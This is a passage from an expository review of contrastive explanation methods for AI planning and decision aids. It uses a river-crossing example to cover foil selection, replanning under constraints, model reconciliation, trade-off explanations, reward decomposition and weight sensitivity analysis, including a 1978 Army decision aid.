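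A larger study found far fewer why-questions. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, showed 100 people videos and written reports of robots doing housework and collected 1,893 questions. About 10% were why-questions, and 28% of those stated a contrast. That share is close to the one in Krarup and colleagues' data, in which 22% of the why-questions named a rival action and another 11% asked about a missing one. In both studies, most why-questions did not state the foil, so the listener had to supply it.

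Wachowiak and colleagues also asked participants to rate how important it was that a robot could answer each of their questions. Why-questions had the second-lowest average rating, 3.58 out of 5, and questions about potential problems had the highest, 4.01. The largest group of questions about potential problems were what-if questions, such as what happens if the robot drops a piece of clothing. The military equivalent would be "what if the enemy holds the bridge in strength?", which concerns a possible flip condition and needs no foil. The participants were considering household chores rather than military decisions, but their ratings are a reason to doubt that users always most want to ask "why this rather than that?"

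*RADAR-X* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2020) came closer to a commander's situation. It describes a decision-support program that proposes a plan, for example to a fire chief, and lets the user suggest an alternative and ask why the program did not choose it. To find out whether people would want this, the team gave 35 students a simple logistics problem. After studying the rules and passing a quiz, every student chose a correct plan. The system then recommended a different plan, which was impossible under the rules the students had learned because the experimenters had withheld two facts.

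Three students accepted the plan anyway and 32 asked for an explanation. A menu offered them two questions. Twelve asked why the system had not suggested their own plan, and 20 asked why it had suggested its plan "as opposed to all other plans". The team takes this to show that a good number of people want contrastive explanations with a specific foil, and argues that experts with a stake in the outcome would want them more.

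That may be so, but the conditions already favoured a specific foil. Every student had just chosen a plan, had good reason to think it was right, and could ask about it with one click, yet nearly two thirds asked the general question. Because the menu included the question about their own plan, we also cannot tell from the study how many would have thought of asking it.

Students who asked about their own plan were at first told only the fact that ruled it out. They could then request the other fact. Of those who did, 83% accepted the system's plan, compared with 42% of those who received both facts at once. This hints that a specific foil makes an explanation easier to absorb. But the first group had at most 12 students, who had chosen their own question, and students can accept a plan without understanding it.

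### Four ways to choose the foil

If most questions arrive without a foil, a planner needs some rule for supplying one.

The simplest way to find out which alternative the user has in mind is to have them name it. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, recommends this after an experiment in which one explanation seems to have addressed the wrong alternative. BDI agents are programs built on beliefs, desires and intentions. One of them, a pancake-making robot, flipped a pancake with a spatula and explained, "I did this because I have a spatula." This explained why it had used the spatula rather than tossing the pancake in the air. Participants preferred a longer explanation that also mentioned that the first side was ready. Winikoff suggests that they had not thought of tossing as a likely alternative. They may have wanted to know why the robot flipped the pancake then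 and not later.

Users can name a foil only if they have an alternative in mind. Krarup and colleagues note that some people want an explanation because they could not form a plan of their own. A partial idea can be enough, since RADAR-X accepts a few actions in a rough order and considers every plan that contains them. Comparing the recommendation with the user's foil also may not show how close the decision was. A commander who asks about the air assault learns that the bridge leads it by 1.0, but may never learn that the ford is only 0.4 behind the bridge.

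A planner that uses its **runner-up** as the foil avoids that problem. In the river example, it would always compare the bridge with the ford, the plan most likely to outrank the bridge if the scores are slightly wrong. Krarup and colleagues' system does roughly the same when someone asks why an action is in the plan "rather than not being used". It forbids that action and plans again, so the foil is the best plan it can find without it.

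However, the runner-up may have nothing to do with the commander's question, or may differ only trivially from the recommended plan. A search program that considers thousands of plans may find that the second best is to seize the same bridge ten minutes later. Comparing those two plans would explain the timing but not why that bridge was chosen.

A third approach is to **predict** what the person would have chosen, as Buçinca and colleagues did in the experiment reported in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024). If a commander's last three crossings were by helicopter, the system might assume that she expected an air assault and explain why the bridge is better this time. This approach follows the psychological theory most closely, but it needs data about the person, and if the commander has changed her mind, the explanation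 will address an option she no longer prefers. In Besch and Gerstenberg's results, what people expected beforehand was the weakest of the three predictors, so even a correct prediction of the commander's own choice could miss the alternative that occurs to her after she hears the recommendation.

The remaining option is to **infer** the foil from the question and its context. In speech, stress often indicates the foil. "Why did *Elizabeth* open the door?" asks why someone else didn't, while "Why did Elizabeth open the *door*?" suggests that she might have opened a window. Typed questions lack this cue. When Besch and Gerstenberg gave their stories to language models, Llama-3.1-70B agreed with people's most common choice of foil in 12 of 15 stories and GPT-5.2 in 10. Two much smaller models agreed in 6 and 5, about what guessing would produce. Newer models may do better, but Besch and Gerstenberg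 advise people using chatbots to state the foil.

Winikoff's program stores its goals in a tree that branches wherever it had a choice, so it can list the actions it could have taken instead. In one example, its goal is to get coffee from a kitchen, a colleague's office or a shop. When a user asks why it picked up its own staff card rather than a colleague's, it answers that it had its own card and that its preferences favored using it. If the question has no foil, the program works out an answer for each alternative and combines them, rather than trying to pick a single foil.

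This guarantees that the answer covers the right foil, provided that the foil is in the tree, but it makes the answer longer and less focused. A commander who asked "why the bridge?" would again get a single list of the bridge's merits, without knowing which of them counted against which plan.

All four rules have trouble with an option nobody listed. Suppose the commander is thinking of a pontoon bridge. The planner's runner-up cannot be a plan it never considered, and Winikoff's program can only combine alternatives from its own tree. A system that predicts or infers her foil might guess the bridge correctly, but would have no score for it. She could name the bridge herself, but Valmeekam and colleagues have users choose actions from a menu, and Krarup and colleagues assume that the user and the planner use the same names for actions and objects.

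The right answer is that the planner did not consider a pontoon bridge. She then knows that the option was neither ruled out as impossible nor scored badly, so the staff can still evaluate it. If officers scored the pontoon bridge at 7 for speed, 6 for protection and 8 for supply, its total would be 6.9, higher than the bridge's, which would show that the recommendation depended on the list of options.

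A deployed planner could reasonably ask the commander for her foil, the alternative she has in mind, and use the runner-up if she has none. Either way, it should name the foil in its answer, as in "compared with the ford, which came second, the bridge is faster". If she meant the air assault, she can see at once that the planner has answered a different question.

### Alternatives added for show

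Choosing the right foil from the list does not help if the list contains only one serious plan. Brender (2025), in *Risk-Decision Methodology*, an article on the Army's website, describes staffs that are used to producing the course of action their commander directed, "with two throwaways". Brender is a retired major who has taught the Army's planning process. The article draws on that experience and does not estimate how common the practice is.

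Throwaway alternatives make a contrastive explanation uninformative even when it is true. Suppose the river commander has made clear that she wants the bridge. The staff then replaces the other two options, the ford and the air assault, with a swim across the river and a long detour upstream.

| Criterion | Weight | Bridge | Swim | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.5 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Protection | 0.3 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
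| Supply | 0.2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| **Weighted total** | | **6.7** | **1.8** | **3.4** |

The planner can now report that the bridge is faster, better protected and easier to supply than the swim. This describes the calculation accurately, but it gives the commander no reason to prefer the bridge to any plan she might seriously consider. The swim is worse than the bridge on every criterion, so no set of weights could rank it first.

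The throwaways also hide flip conditions. With the ford on the list, a patrol's report that the enemy holds the bridge in strength changes the recommendation to the ford. If the only alternatives are the swim and the detour, the bridge still wins easily with its total reduced to 5.5, and a planner asked whether the report matters would correctly answer that it does not. The commander would take this as a sign that her plan is robust, when the recommendation holds only because the staff removed the ford from the list.

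Brender's argument against throwaways is more practical, which is that they can't be reused as branch plans or deception plans. A rejected plan that could have worked can become a branch plan, ready for use if circumstances change, or a deception plan, which the enemy will find believable because it was a real possibility.

Brender advises staffs to develop options that really differ by starting from the main risks to the mission and finding more than one way to counter each. For instance, a staff could suppress enemy air defences with artillery or distract them with a deception, and each method leads to a different plan. The staff then compares the plans by how far they reduce those risks. In Brender's example, artillery would keep the air defences quiet for sixty minutes and the deception for thirty. A commander who asks "why artillery rather than deception?" learns that artillery gives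 thirty more minutes and can judge whether the mission needs them. If the aircraft need only twenty minutes, the difference doesn't matter.

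## Answering by planning the alternative

A decision matrix that recommends the bridge already contains scores for the ford, so comparing the two takes only arithmetic. A search program usually returns only the plan it chose. If the commander asks why it chose the bridge rather than the ford, the program must first plan a ford crossing to compare with the bridge plan.

In *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service*, Cashmore, Collins and colleagues (2019) proposed a program that wraps around an existing planner. The program turns a user's question into an extra requirement and runs the planner again. They argue that people who must authorise risky plans will want explanations from the planner and model they already trust. Krarup and colleagues, a team with many of the same members, later worked out the method in detail and tested it.

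### From a question to a second plan

Suppose a search program plans the river crossing and tries to finish it as early as possible. Its model includes the fact that the far bank at the ford is soft, so trucks cannot leave the water until engineers have laid matting. It recommends the bridge, and the commander asks, "Why seize the bridge rather than wade the ford?" The wrapper answers in four steps:

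1. It turns the question into a constraint: the plan must include wading the ford and must not include seizing the bridge.
2. It adds this constraint to a copy of the planner's model.
3. The same planner solves the restricted problem.
4. The wrapper checks that the new plan also works in the original model, then shows the two plans side by side.

| Recommended plan | Hours | Plan with the ford | Hours |
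|---|---|---|---|
| Shell the far bank | 1 | Shell the far bank | 1 |
| Seize the bridge | 2 | Wade the ford | 1 |
| | | Lay matting | 3 |
| Drive the trucks over | 1 | Drive the trucks across | 1 |
| **Total** | **4** | **Total** | **6** |

The commander learns that using the ford would take two hours longer.

Krarup and colleagues define an explanation problem as a triple, E = ⟨Π, π, Q⟩, where Π is the planning model (the facts, actions, goal and a measure of plan quality), π is the plan the planner produced, and Q is the user's question. The wrapper derives a constraint φ from Q, and Π × φ is the model restricted by that constraint. Every plan for Π × φ must be a plan for Π that also satisfies φ, so a question can only rule plans out.

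The planning languages in common use have no direct way to require that a plan use a particular action, so the team expresses the constraint through facts and goals. The commander's question requires both forcing the ford into the plan and forbidding the bridge. To force the ford, the wrapper adds the fact "the force has waded the ford", which is false at the start. It makes this fact an effect of the wading action and adds it to the goal. To forbid the bridge, the wrapper adds the fact "the force has not seized the bridge", which is true at the start and which the goal requires at the end. Seizing the bridge makes this fact false and no action makes it true again, so any plan that seizes the bridge fails.

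A planner can satisfy such a constraint by adding the action where it serves no purpose. In Cashmore and colleagues' example, a user asks why a warehouse robot drives away from a pallet instead of picking it up. In the new plan, the robot picks up the pallet and immediately puts it down again, which raises the plan's total time from 20.0 to 23.5. A commander who asked why the plan did not use the helicopters might likewise get a plan in which a helicopter takes off and lands, and the force then seizes the bridge as before.

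Krarup and colleagues tried to prevent this by requiring the forced action to contribute to a goal. When a user asked why Tom had not prepared a particular shelf, the new plan was for him to prepare it, put a pallet on it, pick the pallet up again and carry it to its real destination. Preparing the shelf was part of the chain of actions leading to the goal, but the plan would have worked without the detour. Comparing the original plan with one like this can make the user's suggestion look worse than it is.

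### What it costs, and what users made of it

Each answer requires another run of the planner. To measure the delay, Krarup and colleagues took 12 standard test problems about space-station crews, lifts and stacks of crates. For each problem they generated ten random questions of each of seven types, 840 in all, and usually gave the planner three minutes per question. The planner failed to find a plan for 86 questions. For the rest, the median delay relative to solving the original problem was under four seconds on all 12 problems. Some questions took up to two minutes longer than the original problem. Others took up to four minutes less, because a constraint can steer the search away from dead ends.

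The failures were concentrated among questions that asked why an action was in the plan rather than left out. The planner found no answer to 30 of these 120 questions, and this type made up nearly half of the questions people asked in the team's earlier study. Running out of time does not prove that no plan exists. If the planner searches for three minutes and finds no way to use the ford, a commander should not conclude that the ford cannot be used.

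Some of the alternatives were better than the original plans. One random question about stacking crates led to a plan that took a third less time. When that happens, the true answer to "why this plan rather than that one?" is that the planner had not found the better plan.

The team also added questions cumulatively, up to 12 for each of 30 problems, with five minutes for each run. The planner could solve 20 of the problems with all 12 constraints in place. For three problems, it could not find a plan with five constraints, about the number of questions that people asked in the team's second user study.

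That study had 20 volunteers, including students, engineers, a chemist and a copywriter. They imagined working in the warehouse and questioned its plan until they felt they understood it. All of them could see the alternative plan beside the original, and for ten of them the program also coloured the differences and highlighted the costs. Those ten asked an average of 5.1 questions, compared with 3.7 in the other group, and gave a median satisfaction rating of 4 out of 5, compared with 3.

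Both groups saw the alternative plan, so the study shows the value of highlighting the differences but cannot show whether planning the alternative helps. The team also did not test understanding, and satisfaction is a weak substitute for it. The reported p-value, about one in ten million, is too small for the reported test result with 20 independent participants, probably because the analysis counted each person's several ratings as separate evidence.

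Participants commented that they liked comparing plans, but several also wanted reasons. One expected "an argument for the usage of one thing over anything else".

### Which assumption makes the alternative worse?

That participant had found the main weakness of the method. A worse alternative plan shows how much worse the foil is, but not which assumption makes it worse. The ford might come out worse because the bank is soft, because the matting takes too long to lay, or because the program accounts only for time and ignores enemy fire.

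Krarup and colleagues respond by letting the user keep asking questions, and they call the whole process plan negotiation. Each new question adds a constraint to the original model or to one the user has already restricted. The commander could ask why the ford plan includes matting. The planner would then keep the ford, forbid the matting and find no plan, so she would learn that the three hours of matting are unavoidable if she uses the ford. She may eventually accept the bridge, adopt another plan or reject all the plans, and the program cannot determine which.

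Repeated questions can narrow the search. With enough of them, a user can reach any plan that is valid in the original model. They also help with questions that the planning language cannot express, such as why a delivery took so long. In that case, the user can force the start and end of the delivery closer together step by step.

But the questions restrict only what the force does and don't change the facts. If the bank were firm, the force would not need matting, and the ford would take three hours, one fewer than the bridge. A firm bank is the flip condition the commander is looking for. No series of constraints can produce it, because a three-hour ford crossing is not a valid plan in the original model. She has learned from her questions which fact to examine, but to test it someone has to change the problem.

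### Finding the disagreement

Model reconciliation assumes that the commander expected the planner to recommend the ford because her understanding of the facts differs from the planner's. The explanation is the smallest correction to her understanding that makes the actual recommendation look right to her.

In the river example, the commander believes the bank is firm. She estimates that the ford takes three hours and the bridge four, so the recommendation to use the bridge looks wrong to her. The explanation makes one correction, that the bank is soft and needs three hours of matting, which raises her estimate for the ford to six hours. If she is also wrong about the number of trucks, but this doesn't affect which plan is faster, the explanation leaves it out.

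Valmeekam and colleagues adapted this idea to questions with a specific foil. The explanation is the smallest set of corrections to the person's model after which every plan the person had in mind costs at least as much in the corrected model as the planner's best plan costs in the planner's own model. Their program, RADAR-X, concentrates on a stricter case, in which the corrections show that the foil cannot work at all. If the foil would work but costs more, the program gives the difference in cost and lets the user insist on the foil.

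In the RADAR-X demonstration, a fire chief wants to send both small and large fire engines, post on social media and then address the press. The program's model rules out sending both types of engine, and it rules out addressing the press after posting on social media, but the chief knows neither of these things. RADAR-X explains only that posting on social media removes a condition for addressing the press, because that is the smallest explanation that refutes the foil. The chief therefore still believes that both types of engine can be sent.

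RADAR-X then offers a revised plan. The system can keep as much of the foil as possible, ask the user to choose between conflicting actions, or list the largest workable parts of the foil. In the fire example, the explanation took 51 seconds to compute and the lists about 30 seconds each. Valmeekam and colleagues consider these times acceptable where people deliberate over a decision, as in the naval and space missions they have in mind. But the lists require searching through subsets of the foil, and the number of subsets roughly doubles with every action the user adds.

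A correction that persuades the commander may not point to a flip condition. Suppose the river also has a strong current, which she doesn't know about either, so wading takes three hours instead of one. The planner's figure for the ford is now eight hours. Telling her about the soft bank still raises her figure from three hours to six, enough to make the bridge look better. But if the bank were firm, the planner's figure would fall only to five, and the planner would still recommend the bridge. The explanation is true and settles her question, but someone has to test a firm bank in the planner's model, not hers, to learn that it would not change the recommendation.

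The method usually assumes that the planner's model is correct, that the planner has at least an approximate model of the person's beliefs, and that neither model contains probabilities (Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues, 2024, *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios*).

In war, the most troubling assumption is that the planner is correct. If the commander's patrol has just walked the far bank and found it firm, the program will correct her even though she is right, and it could persuade her of something false. A careful interface would present the difference as a disagreement for the staff to check.

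Vasileiou and colleagues relax the other two assumptions for the person's model. Their method weights each belief the person may hold by how certain it is. It then searches for an explanation that makes the planner's conclusion more probable to the person and is unlikely to contradict their beliefs. This helps when it is unclear what the commander knows, but the method still assumes the planner's own facts are certain.

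### Explaining a trade-off under uncertainty

A commander can accept every fact the planner used and still want a different plan, because she cares more about casualties or less about time. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) addresses this case. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model in which each action can have several outcomes with known probabilities. A plan for an MDP is a policy rather than a fixed sequence of actions.

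Their planner minimises a weighted sum of expected costs. For a delivery robot in an office building, these are travel time, collisions and intrusion into private areas. To explain a policy, the program takes each cost in turn and looks for an alternative that noticeably reduces it. It considers only Pareto-optimal alternatives, meaning those for which no other policy is at least as good on every cost and better on one. It then uses a template to describe what the alternative would gain and lose, and to say that the gain was not worth the loss.

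In one example, the robot rejects a route that is five minutes shorter because it would raise the expected number of collisions by 0.4. If the two routes are equally intrusive, a user can infer that the robot's weights make one collision worse than 12.5 minutes of delay (5 ÷ 0.4 = 12.5). Someone who thinks a collision matters less than that should prefer the shorter route. The template gives the numbers needed for this calculation but not the result. A commander could do the same calculation with hours and expected casualties.

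Sukkerd and colleagues tested these explanations on 99 people recruited online. Each person received a list of prices, such as one dollar per second of travel, and had to judge whether the robot's proposed route was the best available at those prices. It was in half of the scenarios, and in the other half the robot had planned with different priorities. Everyone saw the route and its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness, and 50 of the 99 also saw one to three alternatives with an explanation of each trade-off.

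The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 3.8 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 7.1). Sukkerd and colleagues say this made a correct answer 3.8 times more likely, which overstates the effect because it treats odds as probabilities. The table gives the probabilities from their statistical model for a typical person and question.

| Robot's route | Without explanation | With explanation |
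|---|---|---|
| Best for the user's priorities | 68% | 89% |
| Based on other priorities | 44% | 75% |

This is a large improvement, and it is greatest when the planner's priorities differ from the user's, which is when it matters most. In those cases, people without explanations did worse than a coin toss, yet they were about as confident as when the route suited them. However, the people who saw explanations were also given alternatives that they could compare using a calculator, while the others had to find better routes on the map themselves. The benefit may have come mostly from the alternatives and their figures, rather than from the sentences explaining the trade-offs.

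### Splitting up the rewards of a learned policy

Learned policies may contain no explicit weights, but many choose actions by their Q-values. The Q-value of an action is the expected total reward from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards. It is a single number, so it cannot show whether the program ranks the bridge higher for its speed or its safety.

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues split the reward into meaningful types before training. The program learns a separate Q-value for each type, and these add up to the overall Q-value. To explain why it prefers one action to another, it subtracts the other action's Q-values from the preferred action's, type by type. For example, a policy trained on river crossings might give the bridge the same lead over the air assault as the decision matrix did: 0.9 more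 for protection, 0.6 more for supply and 0.5 less for speed.

With ten or more reward types, such a list becomes hard to read, so Juozapaitis and colleagues define a minimal sufficient explanation as the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. Here the short explanation is that the bridge's advantage in protection outweighs its only disadvantage, 0.5 for speed. Although that advantage is sufficient to explain the choice, losing it entirely would not reverse the choice, because supply would still keep the bridge ahead by 0.1.

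The separate values must also describe what the program will actually do. An older method trained each value as though only its own type of reward mattered. In a small grid game, a program trained this way stood directly below a treasure and kept walking into a wall. The separate values showed why. Taking the treasure would end the game, and the value for gold was calculated as if the program would later fetch some gold, which its overall policy never did. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead train every value on the action that is best overall. They prove that each value converges to the correct figure for the best policy when the problem is small enough to store all the values in a table.

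They aimed their case studies at engineers, who could use the values to find faults like this one. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites an experiment by Anderson and colleagues, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, as a sign that reward-based explanations may help laypeople see how a policy's objectives influence its decisions. But the survey concludes that such explanations need further steps before people can act on them.

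A lower value for protection at the ford does not show whether the policy is reacting to the depth of the water or to an enemy battery nearby. The officer also cannot use the current differences in expected reward to work out how much more speed would have to matter before the policy chose the air assault. In a decision matrix, an officer can double the weight on speed and leave the scores alone. But if engineers doubled the reward for speed and retrained the policy, it might fight the rest of the battle differently, and its expected rewards for protection and supply would change too.

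## Changes in weights and estimates that reverse a scored ranking

If officers score every option with numbers, they can calculate flip conditions exactly. The totals in a decision matrix are sums, so officers can find the point where the ford overtakes the bridge by solving an equation. Decision analysts call this sensitivity analysis. It covers only the assumptions that the model expresses as numbers.

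### Changing one number

Suppose the commander thinks the staff may have put too much weight on speed. If that weight changes, the other two must change as well, because the three add up to 1. The usual convention keeps the others in their original ratio, which is 3 to 2 for protection and supply. If the weight on speed is w, protection gets 0.6(1 − w) and supply gets 0.4(1 − w). The totals are then:

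- bridge: 9w + 4 × 0.6(1 − w) + 5 × 0.4(1 − w) = 4.4 + 4.6w
- ford: 5w + 8 × 0.6(1 − w) + 7 × 0.4(1 − w) = 7.6 − 2.6w
- air assault: 10w + 1 × 0.6(1 − w) + 2 × 0.4(1 − w) = 1.4 + 8.6w

The bridge and the ford tie when 4.4 + 4.6w = 7.6 − 2.6w, which gives w = 3.2 ÷ 7.2 ≈ 0.444. The ford wins below that weight. The bridge and the air assault tie at w = 0.75, and the air assault wins above that.

The same method works for the estimate of the enemy. If p is the chance that the enemy holds the bridge lightly, the bridge's protection score is 5p and its total is 5.5 + 1.5p. The ford's total stays at 6.3 whatever the enemy does at the bridge, so the two tie when p = 0.8 ÷ 1.5 = 0.533.

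| Assumption | Current value | Recommendation changes | New recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on speed | 0.5 | below 0.444 | Ford |
| Weight on speed | 0.5 | above 0.75 | Air assault |
| Weight on protection | 0.3 | above 0.364 | Ford |
| Weight on supply | 0.2 | above 0.333 | Ford |
| Chance the bridge is lightly held | 0.8 | below 0.533 | Ford |

Bhattacharjya and Shachter (2008), in *Sensitivity analysis in decision circuits*, call the range within which the best option stays best the admissible interval, and give a general formula for it. The formula applies whenever each option's value changes along a straight line as the number changes. Let V* be the best option's current value and s* its slope, meaning how much its value rises when the number rises by 1. Let Vᵢ and sᵢ be the same quantities for a rival. The rival ties with the best option when the number changes by

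Δᵢ = (V* − Vᵢ) ÷ (sᵢ − s*).

Rivals with a higher slope than the best option give positive values of Δᵢ, and the smallest of these sets the upper end of the interval. Rivals with a lower slope give negative values, and the one closest to zero sets the lower end. The printed theorem swaps the two ends. If the number is a weight or a probability, the interval also cannot go below 0 or above 1. For the weight on speed, the air assault gives 1.0 ÷ (8.6 − 4.6) = 0.25 and the ford gives 0.4 ÷ (−2.6 − 4.6) = −0.056. Adding these to 0.5 gives the interval from 0.444 to 0.75.

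The limits within which a plan stays best are harder to find when the plan involves several decisions. In Bhattacharjya and Shachter's example, a friend decides whether to buy a weather report and then whether to carry an umbrella. She thinks there is a 60% chance of sun, and her best strategy is to buy the report and follow it. This stays best as long as the chance is between 44% and 84%. Outside that range she should decide without the report. Their fast method, which handles every number in the model at once, finds only bounds on these limits. It shows that her strategy is best from 44% to 67% and is not best below 44% or above 89%, but it leaves the range from 67% to 89% undecided. They suggest using it to find which numbers might matter, then solving the model again at a series of trial values to find the exact limits.

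Staff can also use the threshold to decide whether a patrol is worth sending. If they knew the enemy held the bridge lightly, they would choose the bridge, for a total of 7.0. If they knew the enemy held it in strength, they would switch to the ford, for 6.3. Before the patrol returns, the expected total is 0.8 × 7.0 + 0.2 × 6.3 = 6.86, compared with 6.7 without a patrol. Decision analysts call this gain of 0.16 the value of information. If no report could lower the chance that the enemy holds the bridge lightly to below 0.533, the patrol would be worth nothing for this choice.

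Keeping the other weights in the same proportions is only a convention. Kahraman (2002) considers it logical when the decision maker set the weights by comparing the criteria with one another (*Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Multi-Attribute Deterministic Hierarchical Value Models*, a thesis at the US Air Force Institute of Technology). It can be wrong for models that group criteria into categories, because the decision maker may have compared criteria only within each category. *A Practical Procedure for Customizable One-Way Sensitivity Analysis in Additive Value Models* lets the decision maker choose how to spread the change across the other weights. If all the weight taken from speed went to protection, the ford would win once the weight on speed fell below 0.45. If it all went to supply, the weight on speed would have to fall below 0.433.

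Some staffs use whole-number weights, so changing one weight by 1 can be enough to change the result. In an example from Schropfer, where the lower total wins, plan A ranks first on the most important criterion and plan B ranks first on all the others, whose weights total 6. If the most important criterion has a weight of 6, the plans tie at 18 and the staff recommends A. If it has a weight of 5, B wins by 16 to 17. A staff that could not justify choosing 6 rather than 5 could not give a good explanation of why it preferred A to B.

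### Changing two numbers together

Each threshold in the table above assumes that everything else stays the same. If more than one value changes, the bridge could lose its top ranking even with the weight on speed above 0.444 and the chance of light defences above 0.533.

Suppose she lowers the weight on speed to 0.47, and a patrol's report lowers the chance to 0.65. Neither change alone reverses the ranking.

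| Weight on speed | Chance lightly held | Bridge | Ford |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 6.70 | 6.30 |
| 0.47 | 0.80 | 6.56 | 6.38 |
| 0.50 | 0.65 | 6.48 | 6.30 |
| 0.47 | 0.65 | 6.32 | 6.38 |

With both changes, the ford ranks first. When the weight on speed is 0.47, the bridge stays ahead only if the chance of light defences is at least 68%, up from 53% before the weight changed.

Some assumptions that are separate in the matrix also change together in reality. A strongly held bridge would be slower to seize as well as more dangerous. Suppose the bridge's speed score of 9 is an average of 9.5 if the enemy holds it lightly and 7 if the enemy holds it in strength. With an 80% chance that it is lightly held, the total is still 6.7, but the threshold rises from 53.3% to about 65.5%. The patrol's report of 65% would now be enough by itself to change the recommendation. The original matrix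 would not show this, because it has no link between the enemy's strength and the bridge's speed.

### The 1978 Army decision aid

If several numbers can change together, the combinations to test are endless, but a computer can find the smallest combined change that would reverse the ranking. *Sensitivity of Decisions to Probability Estimation Errors*, published in Operations Research in 1968, presented a method for finding this change in a set of probabilities. Ten years later the US Army had a working program that found it for the weights in a comparison of courses of action.

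In *A Prototype Aid for Evaluating Alternative Courses of Action for Tactical Engagement*, Kibler, Watson and colleagues (1978) describe a program they built for division commanders and their staffs on an IBM 5100, an early portable computer. Users compared their plans on 24 factors: six each for terrain and enemy forces, five for their own forces, three for weather and four for risk. On each factor, the best plan scored 100, the worst 0, and any others in between.

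Users then weighted each factor by how much the difference between the best and worst plans mattered, not by the factor's general importance. Speed, for example, should have almost no weight if all the plans would finish within ten minutes of one another, even if it is vital to the mission. In each category, users gave the most important difference a weight of 100 and the others a percentage of that. Finally, they weighted the categories against one another by comparing the highest-weighted factor from each.

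Kibler and colleagues knew of the usual method of varying one weight at a time. They objected that a change in several weights together might reverse the ranking much sooner. Their program therefore looked for the set of weights closest to the user's own at which another plan caught up with the best one. It measured closeness by the sum of the squared changes in the weights, and it required that the new weights add up to 100 with none below zero. The search had four steps:

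1. For each rival plan, find the closest weights at which it ties with the best plan.
2. If any of those weights are negative, set them to zero and solve again for the rest.
3. Discard the result if a third plan beats both at those weights, since the third plan would then have overtaken the best one sooner.
4. Of the results that remain, choose the one closest to the user's weights.

In the river example, the bridge outscores the ford by 4 on speed and trails it by 4 on protection and 2 on supply, so it leads by 4 × 0.5 − 4 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. Because the weights must add up to 1, only each difference's distance from the average difference matters. The average is −2/3, and subtracting it leaves 14/3 for speed, −10/3 for protection and −4/3 for supply. The shortest route to a tie changes the weights in proportion to these three numbers, with the signs reversed. The squares of the three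 numbers add up to 34.67, so multiplying each number by 0.4 ÷ 34.67 = 0.0115 gives the changes that remove the lead. The weight on speed falls by 0.054, while protection rises by 0.038 and supply by 0.015. The new weights are about 0.446, 0.338 and 0.215, and both plans total 6.45.

The air assault ties with the bridge only when the weights reach 0.75, 0.175 and 0.075, a change more than four times as large as the one that makes the ford tie. The bridge's lead over the ford is therefore more sensitive to the weights.

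In this example, the joint search finds a change only slightly smaller than the one the simpler method finds. Its length (the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes) is 0.0679, compared with 0.0685 when the weight on speed falls to 0.444 and the other weights keep their ratio. The difference can be larger with more criteria, because keeping the ratios spreads the weight removed from one criterion over all the others, including those that favour the current winner.

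The report includes a sample printout for three plans. With the user's weights, plan 2 scored 79 and plan 3 scored 51. The program then listed the category weights closest to the user's that would shift the preference to plan 3.

| Category | User's weight (%) | Changed weight (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain | 23.2 | 30.2 |
| Enemy forces | 17.1 | 39.2 |
| Own forces | 50.5 | 3.1 |
| Weather | 9.3 | 15.8 |
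| Risk | 0.0 | 11.7 |
| **Preferred plan** | **2** | **3** |

Kibler and colleagues proposed that the user check whether the changed weights that reverse the ranking still fit what he or she meant. If they do not, the user can be confident in the recommendation, even though the original weights were rough. If they do, the user must refine the judgements, gather more information, or accept that there is no basis for preferring the winner to its closest rival.

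In the printout, the weight on the user's own forces would have to fall from half the total to about 3% before plan 2 lost its lead. Few users would accept so low a weight, so the lead looks safe. The bridge's lead is much weaker. It disappears when the weights on speed, protection and supply change from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.446, 0.338 and 0.215. A commander who gave the first set could hardly say that the second misrepresents her priorities. On Kibler and colleagues' reasoning, her weights therefore give her no basis for choosing the bridge over the ford.

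That conclusion is a little too strong. The test checks whether any acceptable weights produce a tie, not how many favour each plan. If the commander thinks the weight on speed could be anywhere from 0.44 to 0.56, the bridge ranks first over about 96% of that range. The bridge is still the better choice, although she would lose little by choosing the ford if the right weight is near the tie.

The test can also give false confidence, because a user who rejects the closest set of weights that reverses the ranking might still accept one slightly further away. Suppose the commander is certain that protection deserves exactly 0.3, but is unsure how to divide the rest between speed and supply. She would reject the closest set because it raises protection to 0.338. But keeping protection at 0.3, with 0.43 for speed and 0.27 for supply, would also put the ford ahead, and she might find those weights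 reasonable.

The printout has a related problem. Its figures imply that plans 2 and 3 tied on risk, and the search moved 11.7% of the weight to risk because weight there favors neither plan. All three plans may have tied on risk, which would explain why the user gave it no weight. If so, the aid's own rules would forbid giving it any, and a user might reject the changed weights for that reason alone, without considering the other four weights.

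### How officers got on with the aid

Kibler and colleagues first tried the aid on five majors and lieutenant colonels, using a defensive and an offensive exercise from the Army's staff college. Each officer did the same exercise twice in a row, taking about an hour the first time and 35 minutes the second. They scored the plans without much trouble but had difficulty with the weights, because they found it hard to judge a factor's importance by how much the difference between the plans on that factor mattered. Their weights varied between the two attempts, but never enough to change the plans' ranking. Four of the five thought the aid would be useful in the field, and one found it too tedious.

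A larger trial at Fort Leavenworth in May 1978 then had twelve participants, but the team accidentally erased one person's data. Ten of the remaining eleven used both a computer version and a paper version on the same exercise, and for eight of those ten, the two versions ranked the plans in the same order. Participants' two sets of weights had an average correlation of 0.84 in the offensive exercise and 0.72 in the defensive one, which came with much more detailed information. The defensive group also gave weight to factors on which they had scored every plan zero, an error that affected 17% of their weights. The rate fell from 22% on their first attempt to 13% on their second, so practice seems to have helped.

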